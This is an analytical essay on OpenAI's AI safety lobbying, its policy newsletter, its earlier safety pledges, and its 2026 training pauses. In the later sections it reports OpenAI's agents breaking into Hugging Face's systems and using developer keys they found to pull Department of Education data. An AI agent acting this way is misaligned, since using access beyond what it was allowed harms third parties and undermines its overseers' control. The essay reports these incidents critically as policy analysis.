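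OpenAI's support for the audits is the best evidence that its position had changed. Transformer noted that New York's bill had lost a similar requirement because of industry opposition, and the industry group TechNet objected to the one in Illinois because there were no national standards for such audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, told Politico that he had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois for a law without audits. Calvin is a critic of OpenAI. He said the company had worked to weaken the California and New York laws, and it had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

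### The June blueprint

A few weeks after endorsing SB 315, OpenAI set out what it wanted from Congress in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The document's cover is dated June 2 and the company's announcement is dated June 3, probably because OpenAI finished the document on June 2 and released it the next day. Commentators placed the release a day after a White House executive order on AI, which the newsletter dates to June 2.

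In the blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to adopt the main requirements of the three state laws, including annual audits, and to build on them. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. With the federal framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate on other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity. OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors", which clearly departs from SB 3444.

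The most detailed critique is Khan's (2026) *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan asks what it would take to make the plan work, and is most concerned that state laws could be preempted before the federal system is ready to replace them. Congress can preempt state law in a single sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control of an AI system.

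OpenAI's text places preemption after the framework but gives no test for when the framework is in place. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until CAISI is ready to evaluate every new frontier model. Khan also accepts that Congress could copy SB 53's existing duties immediately, so the gap would mainly affect the newer parts of the plan.

The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the agency was most overworked. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for experts. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late, instead of automatic permission.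 This would be a modest change, and a company that wants the evaluations to matter would seem to have little reason to refuse it.

Whether CAISI should be able to block a release is a harder question. Khan grants that it is valuable not to have a single government censor between a company and the public. For most risks, a critical report would put real pressure on a developer, and lawsuits could follow if something went wrong, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework, which came out eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

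Khan also objects that OpenAI left "severe risk" undefined, although the rules on evaluation, liability and whistleblowers all depend on it. A similar problem followed the law on reporting cyberattacks that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The objection is weaker where state laws already supply definitions that Congress could use as a starting point. In SB 315, for example, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

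The questions about independence are harder to answer. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, and few people are qualified for the work. Khan suggests that government staff could do the audits instead, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine. CAISI would also work with the developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up its own development). Khan considers this the companies' most lasting source of influence, because whoever defines the measure also decides what counts as dangerous.

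The blueprint leaves open whether following the rules would protect a company from lawsuits or only help it argue that it had been careful. After SB 3444, OpenAI would do well to answer this in its own proposals.

### From July to September

In July, OpenAI emphasized keeping state laws alike. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed safety plans with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the elements states should share. He warned that further additions could lead to "policy creep". He also argued against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews.

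The newsletter took a similar position that summer. *Keeping America out in front on AI* called for national standards through Congress for three reasons: China already has a national strategy, differing state rules could delay the release of cyber defense tools, and the United States needs rules at home before it can lead on international ones. The piece proposed state action as the alternative if Congress moved too slowly, but even then called for states to adopt common approaches.

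The argument about cyber defense is the newest of these, but it doesn't fit the laws that OpenAI was praising. SB 315 requires a company to publish a report when it releases a model, but not to get the state's permission. Such a law might add paperwork, but it would not cause confusion about "which models can be deployed, when, and to whom", in the newsletter's words, as a state licensing system could.

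OpenAI's tone was more urgent by September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and asked Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. Until then, he wrote, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He also wanted companies to notify other organizations promptly if a model broke through their security and got into protected systems during development or testing.

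The same post endorsed four California bills:

- **SB 813** sets up a process for approving independent organizations that assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, parental controls and other protections for young people who use companion chatbots.
- **AB 1864** makes companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against biological weapons.

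Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The change is clearest on SB 813. Two months after warning states against technical reviews, Lehane supported a state system for approving independent assessors, though he still preferred that the assessments be required at the federal level.

All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to affect any votes. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two of the bills. Late support can still influence a governor. In May, Lehane had told Politico that he and his colleagues had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors' offices.

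### A real change or a better bargain

In May, Transformer described the events in Illinois as a real change of approach and expressed hope it would last. Wisor called OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for audits "a very positive change towards stronger safety measures". Calvin, who had found OpenAI's earlier state lobbying "reactive and haphazard", thought its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

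Others saw companies choosing their own rules, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* argued before SB 315 passed. In September, The Next Web added that large labs already do most of what OpenAI wants the law to require, so the rules would change little for them and could burden smaller competitors. It also noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules.

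The worry about small competitors is a weak criticism of SB 315, because the audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It is a stronger criticism of the blueprint, which doesn't set a revenue threshold yet. The point about cost is fair, because the largest fine for a violation of SB 315 is $3 million, less than 1% of the revenue threshold for audits. But SB 315 makes audits a legal duty rather than a voluntary practice, so OpenAI can't quietly drop them when they become inconvenient, and outsiders will be able to read most of the results.

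In March 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption and liability protection. By September 2026, it was asking for mandatory rules and independent audits. It still wants a single national standard and still claims that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Reverse federalism is a different route to that standard, but it also ends in preemption.

The two parts of this position are in tension. Illinois could require annual audits because no federal law stopped it from going further than California and New York, and OpenAI now wants Congress to adopt the same requirement. If Congress had barred stricter state rules in 2025, the audit requirement would probably not exist. Lehane wrote in September that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But under the preemption in the blueprint, only Congress could strengthen the rules on frontier safety,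 and it has acted much more slowly than the states.

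## How the newsletter compares with OpenAI's earlier safety commitments

By backing audits and mandatory rules in 2026, OpenAI moved back toward a position it had held before the newsletter existed. Between 2018 and 2023, the company warned about the dangers of advanced AI and made specific promises about its own conduct. Neither appears much in the newsletter's first year.

### The commitments of 2018 and 2023

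OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

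The promise gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. The Charter names no one else to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A lab that thinks it is the most careful one can always justify continuing. Still, OpenAI presented the promise as a real restraint. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, cites it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as a way to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

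That May, Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. Companies would have to test their models, let outsiders test them and publish the results. At the hearing he went further and proposed a new agency. According to SecurityWeek, he wanted it to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. A licensing agency could refuse permission for a release, whereas OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would still leave that decision to the developer.

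OpenAI made its most measurable promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than they are. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then to the problem, spread over four years. The company admitted that it had no solution for steering such a system or preventing it from "going rogue".

The team never got close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people.

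The pledge's wording made it hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year or most of the total in the last year. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would amount to 2% of the new total, so it should have become easier to keep. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, possibly of a different total, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, but the team that was supposed to use the compute no longer exists.

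When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. That approach is defensible, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI denied the team the compute it had publicly promised.

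The Charter's promise to help a rival does not appear in Altman's *Our principles*, which OpenAI published in April 2026. Altman expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply in more situations than the old promise, since no rival has to be on the verge of AGI. But it is a prediction and doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. Altman also wrote that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not explain why the promise was missing.

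### Cautious optimists and "doomer elites"

The June 2025 issue about Zhipu AI also included a statement of the newsletter team's outlook, "Call us Cautious Optimists". The team wrote that films and television had for decades portrayed AI as "an existential menace". It accused unnamed people in the industry of "scaring people without offering solutions" and raising money that way.

OpenAI's statements about what it knew and did not know about AI all concerned jobs and the economy. It expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, but could not say how long the change would take, which sectors would suffer or who would benefit. Its reasons for caution also included the scale of the coming changes, the power of the technology, misuse and China's ambitions. It mentioned "incessant red-teaming", which means attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses, but not the possibility that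 people might lose control of AI, a problem OpenAI had called unsolved two years earlier. The 2023 announcement was also frightening, but it offered a way to look for a solution. By June 2025, OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for that work.

The team argued that pessimism discourages people from trying AI and leaves them less prepared for future jobs. That is sensible advice about everyday tools, but it is irrelevant to whether a much more capable system could escape human control, which people can worry about even if they use ChatGPT every day.

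Lehane drew a sharper contrast in *How to Win as an AI Populist*, between accelerationists, who trust the market to sort everything out, and "doomer elites", who predict that AI will wipe out 20% of jobs and want a small establishment group to control it. "Doomer" usually means someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but Lehane uses it for people who predict job losses.

The draft stump speech rejects two extremes, one of which would "slow or stop AI and limit access to elites, experts, and regulators". Altman's licensing proposal was close to that position, because it would have let regulators decide which of the most capable models could be released. The essay's six proposals include safety, but mainly for children. Lehane wanted a single national AI safety standard with age checks, time limits and a ban on companion bots for children, but he did not say what else it should cover.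 This was campaign advice, though, and candidates had told him that voters were worried about their children, jobs and bills.

About a year later, control of AI had moved to the top of Lehane's list. In *2028*, published in the newsletter's November 4, 2026 issue, Lehane (2026) asked future presidential candidates five questions, starting with how they would make sure that AI stays safe and people stay in control. He wrote that humans must remain in control "even as machines exceed human capabilities". He now described accelerationists as people who would let AI advance "without speed limits". By then, OpenAI had slowed some of its own training.

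Lehane, however, uses "control" to mean both whether people can direct and stop AI systems and whether ordinary Americans feel they have power over their own lives, the essay's main theme. He starts his answer to the safety question with consciousness and personhood, citing a finding that 81% of voters say AI couldn't have a soul. That does little to show whether people can control AI systems, because a machine without a soul or feelings can still act against its instructions.

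His polling is more useful on the policy choice. He reports that 24% of voters want AI development to pause and 66% want it to continue. Most of those who want it to continue, 53% of all voters, also want stricter safeguards and oversight. Together, 77% want either a pause or stronger safeguards, so a candidate who campaigned on AI safety would take little risk.

### What 30 issues were about

The OpenAI Forum's website lists 30 issues, the latest from about January 2026. The table sorts them by main subject, using only the titles and short summaries that OpenAI gives there.

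| Main subject | Issues |
|---|---|
| Energy, data centers and industrial partnerships | 6 |
| Jobs, productivity and the AI economy | 5 |
| China and global competition | 4 |
| Public attitudes to AI and technology | 4 |
| Products and how people use them | 4 |
| Regulation and competition policy | 2 |
| The newsletter and OpenAI's structure | 2 |
| Misuse | 2 |
| User safety | 1 |
| Loss of control | 0 |

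One of the two issues on misuse covers malicious uses such as influence operations. The other is about scams, and presents ChatGPT as a tool for spotting them. The issue on user safety covers how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but its summary also includes a call for a universal "Right to AI".

This count is rough, since most issues contain several items and another reader might put a few issues in different rows. The list is also incomplete because it leaves out Lehane's essay on populism, so the team may still have written about losing control of AI in those months. But no issue on the list has that subject as its main theme, while six have energy and data centers.

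### Promoting growth as a change of message

Outside observers had noticed a change in AI companies' positions on regulation before the newsletter began. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* described how top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. Lehane told Axios there had been a "vibe shift" and that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity. Fortune (2025) drew a similar contrast that May, when Altman told the Senate he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Both articles were about OpenAI and its industry rather than The Prompt, but the subjects of the newsletter's 30 issues fit their description.

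The change was real but smaller than it sounds. In his written testimony in 2023, Altman already spoke of keeping the United States in the lead and developing AI with democratic values in mind. He also included a long section on satisfied customers, including a pool installer who used AI to write better emails. The main differences by 2025 were that OpenAI no longer asked for licensing and was much less willing to talk about the worst risks.

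OpenAI publishes evidence about how its models behave in separate safety reports for major launches, which explains why the newsletter contains few test results. This is a less convincing reason to leave out loss of control, because the newsletter's readers help decide whether AI companies need a license or an audit, and many of them won't read a technical report.

OpenAI also argues that wide use is part of safety. Its method, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to release AI in stages and learn from how people use it. Altman made this argument before the newsletter existed, telling the Senate in 2023 that learning from real-world use was "vital" for making AI safer. In his 2026 principles, he extended it to "resilience", the idea that society as a whole has to prepare for new risks. For example, if AI makes it easier to create a new pathogen, people will need countermeasures that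 work against any pathogen. If models become better at hacking, defenders should use them to fix important software first. He added that OpenAI also had to make its systems safe. Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and pointed out that the Charter was more explicit about building AGI safely, while the principles give society a larger role.

Resilience makes most sense when the danger comes from people misusing a model, because wide access also gives defenders time and tools. It offers much less protection when a model causes harm inside the company before anyone else can use it or prepare for it, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

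### The pause of August 2026

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down some of its work, after its own AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up whose website hosts AI models. TechSpot reported that the company cited both the attack on Hugging Face and others and the cyber abilities of its new Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework.

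The newsletter covered the decision that week in an item headed "When progress requires pacing". OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training that uses feedback to improve a model's behavior) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The team wrote, "This is not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." It also described new safeguards, including wider monitoring, more secure development environments and checks earlier in training.

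The facts about the pause are accurate, but the explanation omits both reasons for it, Hugging Face and Astra. The team wrote instead that OpenAI's research gives it "a window into what future models may be able to do". A congressional aide who read only this issue would have thought OpenAI was preparing for a future problem, when its agents had already broken into another company's systems. This was probably the most important safety news OpenAI had ever had for policymakers, and the newsletter left out the part that would have alarmed them.

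In the same issue, OpenAI did request a policy that fits what had happened. It asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This rule would cover the period before release, which resilience and iterative deployment largely miss.

The newsletter followed its item on the pause with one on OpenAI's revenue. Business customers now brought in over half of that revenue, and ChatGPT's advertising was about to expand to 31 more European markets. There is nothing wrong with reporting good results, and the company needs money to pay for safeguards. But in the team's "flywheel", growth also pays for more capable AI, which brings more growth. The revenue item did not mention the need, discussed in the item before it, to slow that process when safeguards fall behind.

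The slowdown cost OpenAI money. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised to Superalignment. Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the hack alone had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

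The problem continued despite the new safeguards. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching federal government websites. In one case, they found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public. Hours later, the company paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

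### A resignation and a proposal for limits

In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned after three and a half years at the company (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that iterative deployment is trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his warning that the failures are growing as AI becomes more capable. Robinson was criticizing OpenAI, not The Prompt, but his criticism bears directly on the argument that use makes AI safer.

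Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because engineers know a good deal about how a reactor can fail, while AI companies often discover a problem only when it occurs. This is OpenAI's reason for learning from how its systems are used. But backups are most valuable when nobody can predict which part will fail. Trial and error works as long as the company can recover from its worst error, and Robinson doubts that companies will always be able to.

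OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the launch of its Astra model that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is better evidence of OpenAI's regard for safety than its statement, since shelving a launch is expensive and a company with no regard for safety would have gone ahead.

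On November 30, Altman and Brockman went beyond defending OpenAI's practices and proposed, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to show that their safeguards work before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman justifying the limits on the grounds that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be impossible for people to control if it were far beyond human understanding. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give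 up human control.

In June 2025, the newsletter team had associated this kind of fear with Hollywood and with people who raise money by scaring the public. OpenAI's two most senior executives later raised it under their own names. Their proposal also returns to the Charter's worry about a race, but with a different remedy. The Charter committed OpenAI to help a careful rival even if no other lab made the same promise, whereas shared limits work only if the other leading labs accept them. Those labs would eventually have to include the Chinese ones that the newsletter has urged Washington to outcompete.
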